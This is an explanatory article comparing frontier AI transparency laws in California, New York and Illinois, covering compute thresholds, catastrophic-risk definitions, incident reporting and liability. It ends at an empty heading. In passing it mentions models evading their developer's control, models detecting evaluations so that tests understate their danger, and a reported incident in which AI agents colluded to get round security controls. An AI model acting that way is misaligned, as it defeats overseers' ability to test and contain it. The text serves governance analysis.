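# How frontier AI transparency laws are designed: disclosure, incident reporting, coverage thresholds and penalties

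## What frontier AI transparency laws are and where they came from

A frontier AI transparency law requires the developers of AI models trained with the most computing power to publish how they manage the models' most severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. It also penalises false statements about those risks. Developers do not need government approval to release a model. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, here the California Act), in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act, here the New York Act), and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315, here the Illinois Act). The three laws now share most of their wording. The European Union imposes comparable duties through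 its AI Act.

### Whom the laws cover

All three state laws define a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform that many.

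AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted California text, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A system built only to predict the shapes of proteins would presumably not qualify, however much computing went into it. The computing total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust an existing model), so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later.

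A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a developer can qualify before it has a finished model to release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only uses, licenses or hosts another firm's model, or builds applications on it, is not a frontier developer. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

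A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains a general chatbot model using 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and owes the lighter set of duties. If it is a subsidiary of a conglomerate with revenue of $10 billion, it is a large frontier developer and owes the full set. A bank with revenue of $50 billion that rents the model for its call centre is neither kind of developer.

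Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Every frontier developer must also report any critical safety incident, a term covering four kinds of event, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but giving it to an outside tester for evaluation does not count.

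Large frontier developers have additional duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for the model in question. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, including before release.

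### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every one of these duties leads back to a single definition, which is the same in all three statutes apart from the way they print the numbers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

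- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk must involve both the stated scale of harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct. Under the enacted text, an escape from a developer's control qualifies only if it carries a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, incorrectly lists the casualty figure and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, which would make any escape a catastrophic risk.

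The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate provision in each statute, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. Without that provision, the billion-dollar threshold would be easy to meet, because a large listed company can lose that much market value in a morning on bad news.

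For example, a model running unattended might break into a hospital group's network and destroy records and equipment worth $1.5 billion. That would be an unsupervised cyberattack causing damage above the limit in one incident, so a foreseeable and material risk of it would be a catastrophic risk. If a criminal gang instead directed the intrusion step by step while the model wrote the code, the attack would have human supervision and, on the wording, would seem to fall outside the second category. If the model carried out 200 unrelated break-ins costing $10 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The statutes do not settle that point. If the $1.5 billion were only a fall in the hospital group's share price, it would not count toward the limit.

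The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes discrimination, election manipulation, lost jobs and ordinary fraud. Because it defines a risk rather than a harm, someone has to judge in advance what is foreseeable and what is material. None of the three statutes defines either word. The developer, who writes the assessment, makes that judgement first.

### From a veto to three statutes

The common template grew out of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. It would have required developers of large models, and the firms supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He still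 accepted the need for regulation. "Safety protocols must be adopted," Newsom (2024) told the state senate, provided that the rules rested on "empirical evidence and science".

Newsom convened academics and other experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, presented the group's findings and set out principles for lawmakers. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) summed up the approach as "trust but verify" and listed transparency, adverse event reporting and adaptive regulatory thresholds among the recommendations.

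Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took up much of this. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the findings that open the statute, the legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 made this voluntary practice a legal duty. The legislature also acknowledged that disclosure is only part of what safety requires, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

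New York now has a similar law, but its legislature first passed a harsher bill in June 2025, before the California Act became law. That bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, forbade them to deploy a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes to be enacted later, a New York procedure known as a chapter amendment. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording, and that legislators negotiated the return of some stricter terms. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as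 amended, replaces the entire December article with a new one. It uses California's definitions almost word for word but includes, among other additions, a shorter deadline for incident reports and a new oversight office with power to make rules.

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois Act copies the same template but, unlike the other two states' laws, also requires an independent third party to audit large frontier developers every year.

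The European Union had started earlier. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, European lawmakers hurried in 2023 to extend their draft AI Act to generative models, and enacted it in June 2024. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice with a chapter on safety and security sets out those duties in more detail. Like the American laws, the EU rules call for providers to assess risks, mitigate them, and describe how in a written framework. CSIS concludes that the EU approach "covers more models, more risks, and a wider set of harms" than any American state law. The EU sets a lower compute threshold, can designate smaller models individually, and includes large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm among the dangers.

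The same comparison finds that the most demanding American proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. A duty that leading companies already perform is workable, and writing it into statute stops them from quietly dropping it. But the laws therefore require little new of those companies, and may be a greater burden on competitors that had published less.

### The three laws side by side

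Some summaries of the New York Act still in circulation describe an earlier version of the text. Many were correct when written. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed out after the December signing that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted law. The current statute no longer contains the $100 million compute test, the phrase "critical harm", the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, or the fines of $10 million and $30 million, so a summary that presents any of these as current law is outdated.

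Newer summaries also contain errors. Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's fines as "starting at $1 million" for a first violation, but the statute makes $1 million the maximum. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers as an improvement on California's law, but the California Act contains the same channel. The table below therefore takes the duties from the statutes themselves, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

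| | California Act | New York Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; rewritten 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
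| Transparency report at each deployment | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
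| Independent audit | None | None | Large developers, yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |

As of December 2026, only the California Act is in force. New York's duties all begin on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, incident reports, ownership statements and whistleblower protections start on the same day. The state's framework duty starts on 1 January 2028, and its audit duty starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

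The Illinois Act does not set a separate, later start date for transparency reports, so from January 2027 a large developer's report must summarise risk assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois will not require for another year. This should cause little trouble in practice, because Illinois and California define a large frontier developer in nearly identical terms, and such a company should already have a framework under the California Act.

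## Liability, required testing or disclosure: how legislators chose

The California, New York and Illinois laws rely mainly on disclosure. To prevent a catastrophe, legislators can also use liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, or required testing, which keeps a model out of use until it passes. A single law can combine these approaches, as SB 1047 did. All three approaches depend on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

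### What each instrument needs

Under liability, victims can sue a developer for damages after harm occurs, and a developer that expects to lose such suits takes precautions. No official inspects the developer beforehand. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused their injury.

Causation is hard to prove when a model is one of several contributors to a harm. Suppose a group makes a nerve agent using a chatbot's advice, a textbook and the help of a trained chemist. Victims suing the developer would have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the chatbot. The developer would answer that the group alone committed the crime. Sharma (2025) observes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies even over more ordinary harms,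 and proposes licensing AI engineers instead.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard analysis of when liability is enough. Shavell argued that liability works better when the people running a risky activity understand it better than a regulator would. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when whoever causes the harm could not pay for all of it or would probably not be sued.

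An example illustrates the last two conditions. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes, and can pay, will take it. A start-up with assets of $1 billion will not, because it can lose no more than $1 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $10 million. A rich developer will also decline if victims could prove their case only three times in ten, because its expected saving is then $30 million.

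Both problems are severe for catastrophic risk, which favours regulation. An engineered pandemic could cost more than any company is worth, and investigators might never trace it to one model's answers. But developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which counts against detailed safety rules written by officials. Shavell advised using liability and regulation together in mixed cases. His comparison did not include disclosure, but disclosure affects two of the factors. It gives officials some of what developers know, and it leaves a written record that could make a later claim easier to prove.

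Required testing avoids waiting for an accident, but someone has to specify the test and the pass mark. Bommasani and colleagues, in the expert report that Newsom commissioned, judged in mid-2025 that evaluation techniques were still "nascent and ad hoc". They also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test might understate the harm a model could do in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework calls for evaluations, audits and comparable reports without stating the groundwork they depend on. Designing a test that distinguishes real help with a pathogen from recited textbook material is much harder than requiring one by law.

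Disclosure requires the least work from the state, since the developer does the assessing and the writing. But the information prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, therefore ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. Few kinds of readers can do much with information about catastrophic risk. A business customer can change supplier, an investor can sell, an official can investigate, and a legislator can write a stricter law. Residents of a city that might be attacked can do very little with a model's risk assessment.

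### SB 1047's duty of care, and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Governor Newsom, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Its duties would have started before training began.

At that early stage, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, and publish it with redactions. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it.

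Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model under limited human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

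"Reasonable care" is the standard of negligence law, and the bill left courts to apply it. They were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could therefore follow its own protocol fully and still lose in court because the protocol was poor, even if its competitors' protocols were no better.

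The state attorney general could sue for damages, an injunction, and civil penalties tied to the cost of the training compute. The injunction avoided much of Shavell's problem because it was available before any accident and did not depend on the developer's ability to pay.

A developer might want to release a new model behind a weak filter even though its tests show that the model gives a novice substantial help with a nerve agent. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release as an unreasonable risk. The California Act requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its assessment and follow its own framework, but it does not forbid the release if that framework permits it.

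Newsom did not directly criticise this mechanism in his veto message. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, and warned that it could "give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. He called for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He rejected the view that California had no role in the matter, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted.

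The California Act, which Newsom signed a year later, is a little odd given those objections. It still selects models by compute, and its duties still ignore the setting in which people use the models. It drops the reasonable-care duty, the shutdown capability, the release ban and the yearly audit, none of which Newsom had objected to by name. The two decisions are easier to reconcile as a judgement about burden, because a threshold that catches harmless systems does less damage when developers must publish a document than when a court may have to rule on a release.

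The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

### The expert report's case for "trust but verify"

Newsom's demand for evidence raised a problem that the expert report calls the evidence dilemma, a term borrowed from an international scientific review of AI safety. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened. Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. They took no position on any particular bill.

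Much of the evidence of growing danger that the experts showed the governor came from documents that companies had published voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The following month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The rest of the argument is historical. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' internal research confirmed the link, but the companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this warning and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill to require a skull and crossbones. Energy companies behaved similarly. According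 to a later study that the report cites, Exxon's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that officials should draw on industry's expertise but have someone independent check its claims. They write, "Transparency alone is insufficient." The cases support this but are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose two industries notorious for concealment. They say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The tobacco case also complicates the argument for replacing liability with disclosure. Lawsuits eventually brought the companies' internal documents to light, though decades too late for many smokers, and produced the 1998 settlement, under which the companies were to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

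California's legislature relied more on trusting developers than on verification, and left out the independent audit that SB 1047 had required. In *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up to the 2025 report by a group that includes several of its contributors, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still defend the approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma. They add that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

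### The deployment ban that New York dropped

New York enacted the kind of release ban that Newsom had vetoed, and then removed it. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* preserves the section as Hochul signed it in December 2025. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate subdivision prohibited deployment if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers also had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. The preserved text gives an effective date of 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so the ban may have been in force for about a week.

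The December text could have required a court to decide whether a model was too dangerous to deploy. Its standard, "unreasonable risk", is vague for a technology without agreed tests, and a judge would often have applied it with hindsight. Under the amended law, a court decides whether the developer published what it had to, followed its own framework and told the truth. Those questions are much easier to answer, and developers can predict the answers.

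Courts have long applied open-ended standards to drivers, surgeons and manufacturers. Without a legal limit on deployment, a developer can report a grave risk, comply with a permissive framework and still deploy the model. The table shows how much each measure relies on the developer's own plan.

| Measure | Limit on releasing a dangerous model | Effect of following the developer's published plan |
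|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No release or ordinary use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Counts toward reasonable care but does not prove it |
| New York, December 2025 text | No deployment if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Does not lift the ban |
| California, New York and Illinois laws as they now stand | None beyond the developer's own framework | Satisfies the duty to follow the framework |
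| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | None | Helps to shield the developer from liability |

### Existing tort law and the Illinois shield

Developers still owe the ordinary duty of care, even though legislators dropped the proposed new one. The California Act repeats a clause from SB 1047 that makes the law's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and preserves existing rights and remedies. A person injured by a model can therefore still sue for negligence or for a defective product, whatever the developer has disclosed.

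The published framework may even help the claimant. If a developer promised to test every model for a certain danger and skipped the test, the claimant's lawyer can cite the framework as a written standard. A developer that tested carefully and published the results has a better defence. Bommasani and colleagues expected both effects and argued that open, independently verified safety practices would reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits.

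A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would have turned that advantage into immunity. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill was titled, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety and security protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model;
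- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

The shield would have covered negligence, the most common ground for an injury suit, because ordinary carelessness is neither intentional nor reckless. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, thresholds and mitigations, and the developer could redact trade secrets. No clause required the protocol to meet a standard of quality. The requirement to follow the protocol applied to the period before release, although many safeguards, such as monitoring users for signs of an attack, operate afterwards. A developer could also skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

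This bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The liability shield applied only to critical harm. Under a literal reading of the bill, a developer whose carelessness led to an attack that killed or seriously injured 99 people could have faced negligence claims for all of them, but one more victim would have made the shield available.

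The argument for a liability shield is that it rewards developers for publishing and spares them a ruinous and unpredictable risk. The main objection, made in Shavell's paper, is that companies protected from liability for following a rule have no reason to do more than it requires, even though regulators write rules with imperfect information and some companies ought to do more. The objection is even stronger when the company writes the rule. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and has no such shield.

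### Does compulsory disclosure change behaviour?

The laws are too new to show whether disclosure makes frontier AI safer. Researchers have studied disclosure laws in other fields for decades and found mixed results.

The best-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The law required factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, but it did not limit the releases. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government published the first figures in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than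 their industry peers did. Nationwide, reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly a decade.

Part of that fall was in reporting rather than pollution, because a plant that used less than a set quantity of a chemical could stop reporting it while still releasing it. Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), found that government air monitors did not always show the reductions that companies reported. Congress also tightened air-pollution law during the same years, so the national total cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. Konar and Cohen's comparison between companies is better evidence, because competitors in one industry faced broadly similar rules.

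Laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches allow a cleaner test, because American states adopted them at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by only 6.1% on average. The reports don't show whether this was because companies improved their security to avoid an embarrassing notice or because customers protected themselves after receiving one.

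Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against mandatory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that disclosure succeeds only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. They add that people already face far more disclosures than they could read. In their view, legislators keep choosing disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, and it can displace rules that would work better.

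The critics' main examples involve consumers facing unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers and patients. Frontier AI laws depend more on researchers, journalists and officials, who read such documents as part of their jobs, so overload is less of a problem. Other parts of the criticism still apply. Anyone could rank factories by the pounds of a named chemical they reported, but a frontier developer describes its risks mostly in prose, against thresholds of its own choosing, which gives investors much less to react to. A catastrophe that has not happened also cannot be measured the way an air monitor measures pollution.

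California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these summaries leave out the practices, standards and rationales that shape the systems. A risk report could have the same weakness if it gave a test result without explaining why the developer considered it acceptable.

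### Disclosure first, or stronger duties now

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). A test written into law in 2024 would probably be outdated by now, whereas a duty to describe current tests goes out of date more slowly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that disclosure can build the "information infrastructure" for later policy.

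This is a good argument for a first step, but it depends on someone taking the next one. Within two months of the California Act's signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that Congress should not adopt it as the national standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the Act with holding developers to their own commitments but says that "mere transparency is insufficient". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which ARI published in August 2026, proposes an alternative. Developers would undergo government examination and audits by accredited private verifiers, and would make confidential quarterly disclosures about how far they had automated their own research. A published report can be of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on it, and this proposal gives the government that responsibility.

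A government's power to block a model depends on what it must first prove. SB 1047 relied on a court to stop a dangerous release, and the state would have had to show an unreasonable risk. A law that required the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk would set a standard that is harder to meet. A model that could help someone build a weapon over a year might not meet it until the work was well under way.

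California's legislators returned to the question on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer interviewed in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), pointed to an incident in which hundreds of AI agents worked together to get round security controls and compromise outside systems, and said there was "more consensus than ever that the frontier needs to be paced".

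Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go well beyond disclosure. As Newsweek describes the bill, developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing resources among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, and someone independent would verify the figures. The California Office of Emergency Services, which already receives reports under the California Act, could then:

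- limit the computing resources that go to frontier research and development;
- delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research;
- require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing resources on reducing risk.

A developer might report that 60% of its computing went to research, 35% to customers and 5% to risk mitigation. The office could then require 10% for risk mitigation. Unlike most of what the California Act makes public, these figures would go to an agency with a specific power to act on them, and the agency could compare them from month to month and between companies.

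They would also lead to arguments about classification. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as risk mitigation or product development, and the developer would have a reason to prefer the first label. A percentage limit would also let a company expand its research as long as it expanded everything else at the same rate.

In *RTFB*, a commentary on the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but admits that a year earlier the fear of poor or heavy-handed implementation would have ruled that out. Mowshowitz supports the bill now because of the prospect that AI systems could be improving themselves within a year, too soon to wait for a federal law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of SB 27 and of a companion bill, AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators at large developers and allow the state to suspend a model's training,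 use or release. If AB 1 passes in that form, California will have more power to stop a model than it would have had under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which left that decision to a court.

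## Compute thresholds: which models are covered

Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but nobody can test how dangerous a model is until it exists. The state laws therefore use training compute as a proxy for danger, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance.

### Why legislators chose compute

A company must secure chips and electricity before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. It can therefore tell whether the run will make it a frontier developer before it spends most of the money. Compute is also fairly easy to measure. Two engineers with the same training records should arrive at nearly the same total, but they might disagree about whether a model gives "expert-level" help with a weapon.

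Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that language models' errors in predicting text fell steadily as training compute grew over several orders of magnitude. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on the same pattern in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill for a September 2025 hearing. The committee reasoned that AI progress comes mostly from scaling up training resources, so the frontier models at any moment are generally those trained with the most compute.

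### Estimating a model's compute

For the language models that these laws mainly concern, a rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in operations. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, which the statutes call model weights. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

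Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, so the state laws cover it. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about 1/28 of the 10^26 threshold.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. The technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a Chinese model with one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Anyone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 9.3 × 10^25 and conclude that Kimi K2 was almost a frontier model.

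A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses them 40% of the time, together they perform an average of 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The legal meaning of "frontier" can be much narrower than the ordinary one. The Assembly committee's examples of modern frontier models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but neither is likely to qualify under the bill it was analysing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, a third of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

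### Which training counts

Because later training counts toward the total, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. If it uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the finished model is a frontier model.

The definitions do not mention the experiments a company runs to find a good training method, and these probably don't count toward the total. Such experiments can use a lot of compute. In March 2026, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at the companies it examined. If experiments are excluded, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations on them, train the resulting model with 7 × 10^25, and remain below the threshold.

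The definitions are harder to apply when one company further trains another company's model. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a small company fine-tunes it on medical records with another 10^22. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model in both California and Illinois, because the compute total includes the original training run. The two states differ on whether the small company is a frontier developer.

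In AGORA's copy of the Act, California's definition covers only a developer that itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The small company has used only 10^22 operations, so the Act does not cover it.

The Illinois General Assembly left those words out. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications include the original training run. A court could still require a company's own training to exceed 10^26 operations, as California does. Or it could count the operations used to train the original model, in which case any business that fine-tunes a frontier model would be a frontier developer. A bank with revenue of $50 billion that fine-tuned such a model for its call centre would then have to meet the full set of duties, including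 the yearly audit.

The narrower reading seems more likely, because the Illinois Act otherwise follows California's template closely and has no provisions designed for businesses like the bank. But a lawyer could argue that legislators who drop a phrase from a template mean to change the result.

Further training can also account for most of a model's compute. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, released Composer 2 in March 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, confirmed in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5 and added more pretraining and reinforcement learning. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as writing that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model.

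If training the base model took 3 × 10^24 operations, as it did for Kimi K2, training Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25. The true figure is probably higher, because K2.5 was trained further than K2, but it would have to be about eight times as high for Composer 2 to count as a frontier model.

California's definition would leave a gap if the same proportions applied at a larger scale. If one company trained a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations and another added 9 × 10^25, the finished model, at 1.2 × 10^26, would be a frontier model. But neither company would have used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the natural reading neither would be a frontier developer, and no one would have to produce a transparency report under California's law. Illinois would cover the second company if its courts counted the operations used to train the base model.

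### How many models cross the line

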